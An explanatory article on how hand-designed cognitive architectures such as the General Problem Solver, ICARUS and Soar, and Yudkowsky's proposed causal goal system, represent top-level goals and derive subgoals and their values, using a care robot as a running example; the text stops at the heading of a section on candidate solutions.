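# How Hand-Designed Cognitive Architectures Represent Top-Level Goals and Pass Them Down to Subgoals

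## What goals, subgoals and cognitive architectures are

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of an intelligent system, consisting of its memories, the formats in which they hold information, and the processes that read and change their contents. In *Cognitive architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) count whatever stays constant over time and across tasks as part of the architecture. An agent's current knowledge and beliefs are not part of it, just as a program is not part of the design of the computer that runs it.

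By this definition, an agent's architecture does not include its particular goals, which a developer or user supplies and can replace. The architecture fixes what form a goal takes, which memory holds it and how subgoals arise from it.

Research on such systems grew out of the attempts at general artificial intelligence that began in the 1950s. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred architectures and surveyed 84 of them, 49 of which were still active. They grouped the architectures by how they represent information. Symbolic architectures manipulate explicit symbols, often with if-then rules, while emergent ones use networks of simple units. Hybrids combine the two, and most designs begun since 2000 are hybrids.

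A few designs recur throughout the literature. Soar, under development since the early 1980s, opens a new problem-solving context whenever its knowledge does not determine the next step. Psychologists use ACT-R to model human memory, reaction times and errors. CLARION combines explicit rules with learned habits of action. The designers of NARS and of CogPrime, the design behind the OpenCog software, openly aim for general intelligence. Whether belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems count as an architecture is disputed. In these systems, an agent commits to some of its possible goals and keeps pursuing them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that John Laird, one of Soar's creators, regards BDI as a toolkit for building agents, not as an architecture. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) nonetheless includes BDI among its ten historical families and credits it with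 a mechanism against goal drift and endless replanning. Because of that mechanism, an account of goals should cover BDI.

### Single-purpose programs and trained networks

Langley and colleagues contrast architectures with expert systems, which perform skilfully in one narrow area. A narrow program often has no need to represent goals. For example, the purpose of a dispenser that releases a pill at eight every evening exists only in its designer's specification. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) grants that an agent could consist only of plans that happen to bring about what its designer intended, but objects that plans fail in unforeseen circumstances. A program with an explicit goal can look for another plan, and it can also accept new goals from its owner or from other agents.

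A trained network also differs in that its behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training, and no designer has set aside a memory for goals. Earlier surveys excluded networks because they lacked breadth. Langley and colleagues had seen no connectionist system with the range of a cognitive architecture, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos found no unified framework in the deep learning of 2016. Large language models have since weakened this argument, but it is still difficult to locate a goal inside them.

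*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to search for a subgoal inside a language model. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four sub-tasks to program in order, and looked for an internal signal of which sub-task came next. They found one in the combined output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. From that output they could obtain a correct description of the coming step about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90 per cent of the time shortly before the step began. However, the model could still largely carry out the step when those 122 heads were cut off from the task text, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers cut off 250. The search therefore found a signal of the subgoal but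 no single place that holds it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model doesn't carry a subgoal forward, but repeatedly works it out from the instructions and the code written so far.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a more sceptical result. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier could not, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. The two findings are compatible, because this experiment covers only the weights of very simple networks, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues examined a large model's activity as it ran. Neither finding gives an engineer a named location where the current goal can be read and edited, as Soar and ACT-R do.

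Developers also combine cognitive architectures with language models. The robot assistant in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) is built around a Soar agent, which uses a language model to translate between human sentences and the agent's symbols and to supply common-sense knowledge. The Soar agent checks the language model's answers against its information about the situation.

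### Goals, subgoals and drives

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly person at home. Its developers have given it the goal "keep the resident well". Each evening, this goal leads to a more specific one, "the resident takes the evening medicine". Because the medicine is in a closed cabinet, that goal leads to another, "the medicine cabinet is open".

"Keep the resident well" is a top-level goal because the robot does not derive it from any other goal. Some writers call such a goal a supergoal, ubergoal or original goal. "The resident takes the evening medicine" and "the medicine cabinet is open" are subgoals, because the robot adopts each one to help achieve another goal. The goal a subgoal comes from is its parent. "Keep the resident well" is the parent of "the resident takes the evening medicine", which is the parent of "the medicine cabinet is open".

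Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as an agent's representation of the courses of events that it prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. This effort distinguishes a goal from a specification, which describes desired behaviour but doesn't cause anything to produce it. In the scheme they find across agent programming systems, an agent adopts a goal, may suspend it while other things take priority, makes and executes plans for it while it is active, and drops it once it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

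*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) sums up the usual principle that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal is instrumental to goals it already has. This defines a subgoal well enough, but it cannot explain the first goal in the chain. A developer can write that goal in, or give the agent drives, which are standing needs, such as energy or safety, that vary in strength and give rise to explicit goals. The robot's need for charge is a drive. It grows as the battery drains, until it is strong enough to produce the goal "I am at the charging station".

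Which goals matter at a given moment also depends on context, meaning the facts of the situation that bear on the choice between goals. Choi's *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture* gives a driving example in ICARUS, an architecture built around hierarchies of skills. A simulated car keeps the goal of reaching the same destination throughout the example. It gains the goal of stopping when a pedestrian steps into the road, and drops that goal when the pedestrian has gone.

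### Reaching a state and keeping one

The robot's top-level goal, "keep the resident well", is a maintenance goal, which has no finishing point. The two goals below it are achievement goals, which the agent drops once the desired state comes about. One of these is "the medicine cabinet is open". *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover that has an achievement goal of performing a particular experiment and a maintenance goal of always having enough charge to return to base.

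van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the difference in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Let φ stand for some condition, such as "the resident is well".

| Goal | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇φ | φ holds at some point |
| Maintenance | □φ | φ holds at every point |
| Maintenance for a limited time | φ U ψ | φ holds until ψ becomes true |
| Reactive maintenance | □(¬φ → ◇φ) | whenever φ fails, it later holds again |

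The last row sets no limit on how long φ may fail, so a robot with a reactive goal of keeping the resident well could wait for an illness and then treat it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) contrasts this with proactive maintenance, in which the agent avoids situations that would violate the goal. A robot that refuels when its tank falls below a threshold is reacting. Giving medicine every evening to a person who feels fine makes sense only if the goal is proactive, which requires the robot to predict what will happen if it does nothing.

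Achievement goals and maintenance goals can also conflict. If an agent can foresee that pursuing an achievement goal will break a maintenance goal, Harland and colleagues judge it rational for the agent to suspend or abandon the achievement goal. The robot's subgoal ◇φ, where φ is "the cabinet is open", doesn't include closing the door again. Leaving the cabinet open satisfies the subgoal but may give a confused resident access to every other medicine inside. The robot can detect this problem only by checking its top-level goal.

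### Means-ends analysis

The idea that a program could produce its own subgoals goes back to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built with the programmer J. C. Shaw. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. In its central method, means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the desired one, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator (an action with known conditions and effects) that reduces differences of that type. If the operator's conditions do not yet hold, the program treats making them hold as a new problem and approaches it in the same way.

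For the robot's evening task the method runs as follows.

1. In the present state the medicine is in the cabinet. In the desired state the resident has taken it. The first difference is one of place.
2. A table that links types of difference to operators gives "carry the medicine to the resident" as a way to reduce differences of place.
3. This operator has a condition: the robot must be holding the medicine. It cannot pick the medicine up, because the cabinet door is closed.
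4. The difference between a closed door and an open one becomes a problem of its own, with the subgoal "the medicine cabinet is open".
5. The table gives "pull the handle". The robot is standing at the cabinet, so the conditions of this operator hold. The robot pulls, and the difference disappears.
6. Work resumes on the operator from step 2. The robot picks up the medicine and carries it to the resident, who can now take it.

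The robot derived the subgoal "open the cabinet" from an unmet condition of an action that would help achieve the parent goal. Nobody had written that subgoal into its instructions, and if the medicine had been stored elsewhere, the same procedure would have produced a different one.

Later architectures adopted means-ends analysis. PRODIGY, developed from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, adds control rules that select, reject or prefer certain operators and goals. Without such rules, Langley and colleagues explain, it chooses at random and backtracks when a choice fails. ICARUS uses means-ends analysis only when it has no stored skill that applies. After a success, it saves the solution as a new skill with an ordered list of subgoals. The following evening, a robot of this design would go to the cabinet without any search, because the list already contains that step. This saves effort, but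 the robot then follows a subgoal whose justification it worked out earlier.

### Two events and four questions

Designs differ in how they handle two kinds of interruption. In the first, a visitor hands over the evening medicine while the robot is on its way to the cabinet. The resident still has to take it, so the parent goal stands, but the robot should drop the subgoal of opening the cabinet because it no longer serves that goal. In the second, a smoke alarm sounds. The resident still needs the medicine in the cabinet, so each subgoal still serves its parent goal, but getting the resident to safety matters more for the moment. The robot should suspend the medicine task and return to it later.

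How an architecture copes with these events depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Where does the top-level goal reside? It may be an entry in a memory, a set of rules, a drive, or only an intention of the developers.
2. What passes down to a subgoal: a number that expresses its value, a logical link to the parent, or only control, in the sense that the subgoal runs next?
3. Does the link to the parent last for as long as the subgoal does?
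4. What changes when the situation changes?

In the General Problem Solver, the top-level goal is the problem that the user enters. The program passes only control down to a subgoal. A subgoal such as "the medicine cabinet is open" would carry no record of how much the medicine matters, and the program would return to the parent goal only after the subgoal had succeeded or failed. This did no harm in the puzzles and proofs on which Newell, Shaw and Simon tried it, because such problems do not change while the program is working. A household robot using only this method would open the cabinet even if it were already holding the medicine.

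ICARUS handles the visitor better. Langley and colleagues describe it as starting from the top-level goal on every cycle and working downward only through skills whose goals are unmet. Once the robot has the medicine, the goal of fetching it is met, so ICARUS no longer follows the path of skills that involves the cabinet door. For the alarm, a programmer using Choi's extension could store the goal "the resident is outside", which becomes active when smoke is detected and has a higher priority than the medicine. The programmer sets the default priorities by hand. In the driving example, they are 10 for stopping for a pedestrian, 5 for avoiding a car and 1 for cruising in lane. ICARUS adjusts these numbers to the situation, but it does not calculate them from the goals' expected outcomes.

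## Deriving a subgoal's value from what it is predicted to achieve

In ICARUS, a programmer decides how much each goal matters. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes that an AI should instead calculate this from what it expects each goal to bring about. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published this book-length document about "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people without harming them. Nobody went on to build the ideal it describes.

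Yudkowsky calls the design a causal goal system. Each goal has a desirability, a number for how strongly the system favours it. A top-level goal's desirability does not derive from any other goal. A subgoal takes its desirability from its parent, in proportion to the system's confidence in its prediction that achieving the subgoal will bring about the parent. The subgoal keeps its desirability only while the parent remains desirable and the system still predicts that the subgoal will lead to it.

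### The rule and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky states the rule in words. In notation that he does not use, with S for the subgoal, G for its parent and V for desirability, it is:

V(S) = P(G | S) × V(G)

P(G | S) is the probability that G comes about if the system brings about S. Suppose the robot's top-level goal, "keep the resident well", has a value of 100, and the robot estimates a 0.8 probability that taking the evening medicine will achieve it. The subgoal "the resident takes the evening medicine" then has a value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the robot learns that the medicine is less effective than it believed and lowers the probability to 0.5, the subgoal's value falls to 50 without anyone having to edit the subgoal.

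This simple form assumes that the resident will certainly fall ill without the medicine. If the resident has a 0.5 chance of staying well anyway, the medicine adds only the difference:

V(S) = [P(G | S) − P(G | not S)] × V(G)

The value is now (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 30. Yudkowsky's own example includes this subtraction. Taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and refraining from it has 8.94, so A's net desirability is 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A therefore has a value of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. When one of A's consequences becomes less valuable, A's net desirability drops to 10.06 and E's value drops to 8.35, although E is still just as likely to lead to A.

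The probabilities have to describe causes, because two events can occur together without either producing the other. Yudkowsky imagines a simple AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor, whose goal is to produce a loud noise, worth 100. During a thunderstorm it records flashes followed by bangs. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise and, if that is right, expects a noise after 95 per cent of flashes. Flashing the monitor is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, against a penalty of 1 for doing it. The AI flashes the monitor and the microphone picks up nothing. Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 17 per cent. A second failure lowers it to 1 per cent, the expected gain falls below the penalty, and the AI stops. Yudkowsky argues that a system that passed value along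 associations would keep flashing the monitor.

The same calculation handles both interruptions. Once a visitor has handed over the medicine, opening the cabinet no longer raises the chance that the resident takes it. The difference in the brackets is zero, so the subgoal has no value, though its parent goal keeps its value. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot compares giving the medicine first with taking the resident outside first. Suppose it predicts a 0.3 probability that the resident will be well in the morning if it gives the medicine first, and 0.7 if it goes outside first. It takes the resident outside, then returns to the medicine once the resident is safe. The robot values both options by the same top-level goal, so no programmer has to give the alarm a priority number.

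### Why values cannot simply be multiplied down a chain

The subgoal "the medicine cabinet is open" is two steps below the top-level goal. If opening the cabinet has a 0.9 chance of leading to the resident taking the medicine, multiplying again gives it a value of 0.9 × 80 = 72. This method often works, but it can give a badly wrong value. Yudkowsky points out that C may usually lead to B, and B usually to A, even though C never leads to A. B then inherits desirability from A, but C should inherit none from B.

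Suppose that the resident dislikes swallowing tablets. If the robot crushes the tablet into some jam, the resident takes it 90 per cent of the time. Taking the medicine keeps the resident well on 80 per cent of evenings. Multiplying gives crushing the tablet a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. However, this is a slow-release tablet, and crushing it releases the whole dose at once, which in this example always makes the resident ill. The robot's records for 100 evenings on which the resident took the medicine look like this:

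| How the resident took the tablet | Evenings | Evenings on which the resident stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 90 | 80 |
| Crushed | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The figure of 0.8 is correct for taking the medicine in general, but the true figure for taking it crushed is 0. The full calculation, with C for crushing the tablet, B for taking the medicine and A for staying well, is:

P(A | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B, C) + P(not B | C) × P(A | not B, C)

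P(A | B, C) is the probability that the resident stays well after taking the medicine in crushed form. Multiplying down the chain replaces this with P(A | B), so it uses 0.8 here instead of 0. It also omits the last term, which covers the evenings when the resident refuses the jam. If the resident always falls ill on those evenings too, crushing the tablet has no chance of achieving the top-level goal.

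Multiplication is therefore safe only if how the robot achieves B does not affect what B leads to, and C contributes to A only through B. In his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky illustrates the first requirement with a person who must get into a car to drive to the supermarket. Getting into the car normally leads to driving it, but nobody would get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

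Yudkowsky traces such failures to the descriptions that goals contain. "The resident takes the medicine" covers many different events, and some of them don't have the usual result. In a causal goal system, a subgoal is desirable only because it is predicted to lead to a top-level goal, so desirability doesn't pass down to it in cases where that prediction fails.

A chain also leaves out side effects, such as the risk to a confused resident if the cabinet stays open. If the robot also predicts these effects, closing the cabinet afterwards has its own value.

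The forum post *terminal vs instrumental* describes the value of a means as a "nonlocal" property of an event, because that value depends on what is expected to follow the event. The values along a chain therefore cannot be added. Adding 100 for the resident's health, 80 for the medicine and 72 for the cabinet would count the same benefit three times.

### Subgoals as stored predictions

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay reduces decision-making to four elements: a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and the probability of each outcome given each action. With a for an action, o for an outcome and U for utility, the expected utility of an action is:

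EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In the essay's example, a person can give penicillin to a sister who has a dangerous infection. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The formula contains no subgoals, so penicillin affects the result only by changing the probabilities of the outcomes.

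*Creating Friendly AI* describes subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals". Caching a result means storing it for later use. Yudkowsky argues that an agent with enough computing power could do without subgoals and predict how far each possible action would fulfil the top-level goals.

He had reached a version of this idea by February 1999, when he told a mailing list that goals were a "messy, rigid, and inefficient" way of caching decisions, although they sped up reasoning considerably. Brown (1999), in *RE: Comparative AI disasters*, replied that a shared store of goals also keeps the parts of a system working together. If one part adopts a subgoal, the others can detect it and respond to it, and they soon detect if it disappears. An agent with unlimited computation might not need separate parts, so Brown's point does not refute the theoretical claim, but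 it gives the designer of a practical architecture a second reason to store subgoals explicitly.

Caching greatly reduces the number of action sequences to compare. A robot with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Given three useful intermediate states that divide the task into four stretches of five steps, it has 100,000 sequences to compare in each stretch, or 400,000 in all. Even Deep Blue, IBM's brute-force chess computer, needed a shortcut of this kind because it could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. It valued positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces matter in chess only for their contribution to winning.

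The drawback of storing values is that the robot may act on one after the reason for it has gone. If it calculated at seven o'clock that opening the cabinet was worth 72, and did not revise that value when the visitor arrived, it will open the cabinet needlessly. Yudkowsky calls this delayed change propagation and warns that it can contribute to "subgoal stomp", in which pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was meant to serve. Even an up-to-date stored value can mislead, as with the crushed tablet, because it describes the usual case.

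Yudkowsky suggests proposing a plan with rules of thumb that need little computation, then checking the whole path from the action to the top-level goal before acting. Some actions need a wider check than others. An AI about to drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window should devote more computation to the consequences than one about to open a bottle of Coke. With too little computation, the first AI may fail to predict even an obvious injury, however much it knows about gravity and human bodies.

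### Cleanly causal systems

A causal goal system can still store its subgoals as separate objects, each with a value attached. Yudkowsky calls a system *cleanly* causal if it can be viewed as containing only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal is then just a belief that one event will lead to another. For the robot, having the subgoal "the medicine cabinet is open" would mean believing that opening the cabinet will help the resident take the medicine, so the robot would lose the subgoal if it lost that belief.

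Yudkowsky makes Friendliness the only top-level goal of such a system. He insists that the other goals get their value from Friendliness, so it does not overrule them. Overruling would require a second goal with its own value, which a clean system does not contain.

The difference affects what the robot does. Suppose its developers make tidiness an independent goal worth 30. Tidying the kitchen at night would wake the resident and lower the chance of the resident staying well by 0.1, a loss of 10. The robot tidies anyway, for a net gain of 20. In a clean system, tidiness matters only because it helps the resident, for instance by preventing falls. Tidying at night prevents no falls because the resident is in bed until morning, so its value is −10 and the robot waits until then.

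Yudkowsky therefore advises programmers never to turn one of their own subgoals into a top-level goal for the AI. For example, he thinks a team that wants its AI to concentrate on improving itself would be wrong to make self-improvement an independent goal with a higher value than Friendliness. The programmers want self-improvement because a more capable Friendly AI would do more good later, and they should give the AI that reason. The AI would then derive the value of self-improvement from the good it is predicted to do, as the programmers do.

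Programmers can tell the AI that one thing leads to another before it can work out why, and the AI treats their statement as evidence. In one calculation, the AI starts with a 10 per cent probability that curiosity leads to discoveries. When a programmer says that it does, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent, because the AI expects programmers to make that claim falsely only once in 10,000 cases.

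Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no independent drive to explore can still keep exploring after many failures if its programmers tell it in advance that exploration rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. If the AI is 98 per cent confident of this and expects one success in a thousand tries, its confidence falls to 90 per cent after 1,694 consecutive failures and to 1 per cent after 8,483. This depends on the programmers knowing roughly how often success should come. If they overstate the rate, the AI will give up too soon.

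Clean systems also assume that ends and means are sharply separated. The 2007 essay treats the utility of outcomes and the expected utility of actions as different data types, with no conversion from expected utility back to utility, but acknowledges that the human brain does not separate them so clearly. A later forum post, *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, questions the distinction itself, suggesting that an agent also constructs its values while gaining resources. If so, pursuing subgoals could change the top-level goal. A programmer can prevent this in a hand-built system by making the top-level goal a separate entry that no subgoal can alter, but a system that learns its goals has no such barrier by default.

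### Accuracy and cost

A subgoal inherits desirability from its predicted effects even when the prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that desires a wet sponge, believes that fire makes sponges wet, and so sets the sponge on fire. The robot would pursue a harmful treatment with full force if it were confident that the treatment worked. A clean design ensures that a subgoal follows the robot's beliefs, but it doesn't make those beliefs true. Some of Yudkowsky's other proposals address this problem, including "injunctions", which are rules the AI follows even when breaking them seems better based on its predictions.

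Yudkowsky argues very confidently that an AI on fast hardware could recheck all the parent goals before any major action using very little computing time, and that a well-designed clean system would never run more than 1 per cent slower than one that spreads value by association. He reports no measurements for this because he had no working system to measure.

The claim is plausible if rechecking means looking up stored links, since a chain of five links takes five look-ups. Estimating the links again takes much more work. When the visitor arrives, the robot has to predict whether the visitor will give the resident the medicine, and the arrival may also affect predictions about dinner, the front door lock and the cleaning. A robot with 200 subgoals, each five links from the top, would have to revise up to 1,000 predictions whenever a belief changed, and beliefs about a household change all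 the time.

Yudkowsky accepts approximations if full updating takes too much computation, provided that the AI treats an outdated value as a malfunction and the exact calculation as the correct standard. He also expected any working mind to be much messier than the mathematics. Allowing approximations makes the proposal easier to build but weakens its protection, because an AI that acts on an outdated value can recognise the mistake only afterwards, and some mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine, are hard to undo.

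Goertzel, who was developing an AI design called Novamente, questioned whether a system needs this structure and objected that Yudkowsky's approach creates a hierarchy of values artificially. According to the mailing-list post *Novamente goal system*, Novamente has no built-in hierarchy of goals but could approximate one if its programmers constantly supplied activation to a goal of maximising Friendliness and encouraged the system to link its other goals to that one. The hierarchy would then depend on parameter settings, whereas in a clean system it follows from what desirability means.

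In the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, commenters report that Yudkowsky considers the document obsolete. One finds it short of mathematical rigour, though others still recommend it. The expected-utility formula in the 2007 essay supplies some of the missing precision but doesn't reduce the work of updating. A designer can reduce that work by recording the beliefs each subgoal depends on. When the visitor hands over the medicine, the robot then needs to recheck only the subgoals that depended on the medicine being in the cabinet.

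## How Soar creates subgoals and withdraws them when their reasons change

Soar records the facts that its work on a subgoal has relied on, and it discards that work when one of those facts changes. Yudkowsky's ideal system instead keeps a subgoal only while it predicts that the subgoal will serve its parent, and Soar doesn't have such a prediction built in. Soar's mechanism exists as working software, and its developers have measured the overhead.

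### The decision cycle

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory and its knowledge of how to act in if-then rules. Working memory has no predefined structure for goals (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). According to the current Soar manual, a programmer can store a goal explicitly, as a description that rules compare with the situation, or leave it implicit in rules that recognise when the task is finished. In the manual's example program, which stacks three blocks into a tower, the goal is implicit in a rule that detects the finished tower and halts the program. The goal "keep the resident well" could be an entry in the robot's working memory, or exist only in the rules that respond to falls, hunger and missed medicine.

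Soar acts by choosing operators. An operator may be an action in the world, such as moving forward, or an internal step, such as adding two numbers. The choice takes place in a repeating cycle:

1. Soar adds new data from its sensors to working memory.
2. All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, some propose operators, and some create preferences, which are statements about how good the proposed operators are.
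3. A fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Other rules apply the selected operator by changing working memory or issuing a motor command.
5. Soar sends any commands to the motors.

At eight in the evening, the robot's rules might propose the operators "give the medicine", "tidy the kitchen" and "recharge". A preference can reject an operator, prohibit it, require it, or rate it better or worse than another, or best or worst overall. The decision procedure applies these preferences in a fixed order. It first checks for a required operator, then removes the prohibited and rejected ones. Next it removes any that are worse than another candidate, and then it applies "best" and "worst". If one rule rejects recharging because the battery is nearly full, and another rates the medicine better than tidying, Soar selects "give the medicine".

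To handle the smoke alarm, the programmer only has to add one more operator, "take the resident outside", and a rule that ranks it above the others whenever there is smoke. Soar re-evaluates its preferences whenever they change, so it drops the medicine operator at once and selects the new one at the next decision. When the danger has passed, the rule that proposed going outside no longer matches, and the robot can select the medicine operator again. As in ICARUS, the programmer has decided in advance that smoke comes first, but in Soar this priority is a ranking instead of a number.

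The rules differ in how long their effects last. An inference, proposal or preference disappears as soon as the conditions of its rule stop matching. Changes made by applying an operator persist until another operator removes them or Soar deletes the state that contains them. These changes must persist because many actions make their own conditions false. For example, a block must be clear before another block can be placed on it, and it is no longer clear afterward.

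### Impasses and substates

Soar reaches an impasse when its rules do not settle what to do next. It then creates a substate, a new problem-solving context linked to the state where the impasse arose (the superstate). Laird prefers "substate" to the older name "subgoal" because the state contains more than a description of the subgoal. He distinguishes three kinds of impasse.

In a *state no-change* impasse, no rule proposes an operator. For example, the robot might have no rule for dealing with an unfamiliar seal on the medicine box. Soar then uses the substate to find a suitable operator, perhaps by asking a person for advice.

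In an *operator tie or conflict* impasse, rules propose several operators, but the preferences either don't single one out or contradict each other. If the robot could either fetch the medicine or ask the visitor to bring it, it could use the substate to simulate the result of each option and create a preference for the better one.

In an *operator no-change* impasse, Soar has selected an operator but cannot complete it immediately. Task hierarchies usually come from this kind of impasse. No single rule carries out "give the medicine", so rules in the substate propose smaller operators such as "go to the cabinet", "open the cabinet" and "carry the medicine to the resident". If "open the cabinet" is also too complex to apply directly, Soar creates another substate below the first. The same impasse can also arise because a movement takes time, in which case the robot only has to wait.

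The manual also describes a *constraint-failure* impasse, which arises when rules both require and prohibit the same operator, or require two different operators at once. Further preferences cannot resolve it, so the program cannot progress until one of the conflicting rules stops applying.

Soar creates a subgoal when it lacks the knowledge to continue, whereas means-ends analysis starts from an unmet condition. Soar can use means-ends analysis, search or remembered instructions to find the missing knowledge.

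Any structure that a substate adds to a superstate is a result. In a tie, the result is a preference, which lets Soar choose an operator in the superstate. This ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results. A change in the world can also end an impasse. In Laird's example, a person takes away all but one of several blocks while an agent is working out which to move. Only one proposal remains, so Soar selects it and removes the substate.

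When a substate returns a preference as a result, Soar builds a temporary rule called a justification, whose conditions are the superstate facts that the reasoning relied on. Like other inferences, the preference lasts only while those facts hold. If the robot decides to fetch the medicine itself because the visitor is asleep, the preference disappears when the visitor wakes up. A motor command, however, persists after the reasons for it have gone, because it is part of applying an operator.

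### What a substate inherits

A substate inherits a problem to solve and access to everything in the states above it, but not a share of the parent goal's value. If the robot's developers decided that the medicine mattered twice as much, nothing in the substate for opening the cabinet would change. Soar would keep working on that substate as long as the operator above it stayed selected.

Numbers enter Soar through numeric preferences, which estimate the future reward from choosing an operator in a given situation. Soar adjusts them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its choices by using the rewards that follow them. One of the two standard update rules that Soar supports is:

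Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Q is the current estimate for the chosen operator, r is the reward received and Q′ is the estimate for the next operator. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the robot's estimate for pulling the cabinet's left handle is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot receives a reward of 10 when the door opens. If no operator follows in that substate, Q′ is 0 and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 2.8.

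The reward of 10 comes from a rule that a programmer wrote for this substate. Laird explains that the standard version of Soar has no built-in rewards, and that each active substate has its own rewards and updates. The value of an open door therefore need not be related to the value of the resident's health. A badly chosen reward can do only limited harm, because the numbers affect only the choice between operators in the same state. The reward for opening the door, however large, can't outweigh the preference for leaving the house, which belongs to the top state. Numeric preferences also count only when symbolic preferences don't settle the choice. Laird recommends using symbolic preferences to rule out dangerous actions from the start, leaving reinforcement learning to handle the remaining uncertainty.

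A substate that compares two operators may also estimate the expected outcome of each and return the estimates to the superstate as numeric preferences. A programmer could use such a substate to carry out Yudkowsky's calculation, but the calculation would be part of the agent's knowledge, and Soar would not require it.

### Chunking

Working in a substate takes time, so Soar can save the outcome as a new rule, called a chunk. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the superstate facts they tested. Those facts become the conditions of the chunk, and the result becomes its action. Soar replaces specific objects with variables where the reasoning allows it, so that the chunk also applies in similar situations. When one occurs, the chunk fires and produces the result in one step, so no impasse arises and Soar doesn't create the subgoal.

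*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, reports that a single chunk can replace hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents. Chunking now generalises much better than it did in earlier versions. An arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 learns only 8 under version 9.6, because each rule covers many more cases.

A chunk keeps an action and its conditions but drops the reasoning that connected them. On the first evening, the robot might work out that it should go to the cabinet because the medicine is there and the resident needs it. The chunk it learns might be "if 'fetch the medicine' is the selected operator, go to the cabinet". On later evenings, the robot has no substate in which to check what the trip is for. ICARUS, by contrast, saves a skill with its subgoals still listed.

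If a rule in the substate tested an explicit goal in the superstate, such as "the resident takes the evening medicine", that goal becomes a condition of the resulting chunk, which then fires only while the robot has the goal. An implicit goal does not appear in the chunk. By default, Soar also leaves out the preferences that guided choices within the substate. This is harmless if they only made the search faster, but if they helped make the answer correct, the chunk may fire where the original reasoning would have reached a different conclusion.

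Facts recalled from long-term memory can also cause errors. Suppose the robot recalled the medicine's location into the substate. Soar treats that fact as belonging to the substate, so the chunk does not include it as a condition. If the family later moves the medicine to the kitchen and tells the robot, the stored fact changes, but the chunk still sends the robot to the cabinet. The programmer can prevent this by having the robot recall the location in a higher state, so that the location becomes one of the chunk's conditions.

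Chunking is off by default. Even when it is on, Soar does not add a chunk if the reasoning involved a random choice or a choice based on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might give a different answer next time. Developers looking for a fault can turn on a tool called the explainer to record the reasoning behind a chunk, but Soar does not use this record when the chunk fires.

### When a stored conclusion outlives its reasons

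Chunks are designed to outlast their substates. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) addresses a different problem, which can arise while a substate still exists. The paper distinguishes entailments, which a system keeps only while the reasons for them hold, from assumptions, which persist. An assumption in a substate often depends on facts in the states above. If those facts change, the assumption can remain and lead the agent to act on a situation that no longer exists.

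One example comes from TacAir-Soar, a set of Soar agents that fly simulated military aircraft. Before intercepting an enemy, an agent counts the aircraft on each side. It chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more aircraft, and an offensive one otherwise. The count has to be an assumption because the agent builds it up one aircraft at a time, replacing the old total at each step. If an enemy plane then flees, leaving the numbers equal, the agent should switch to the offensive attack. But the old count is still in memory, so the agent continues the defensive attack, while other friendly pilots may be expecting the offensive one.

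The household robot has the same difficulty if the visitor hands over the medicine after the robot has stored a plan to fetch it from the cabinet.

### The candidate solutions

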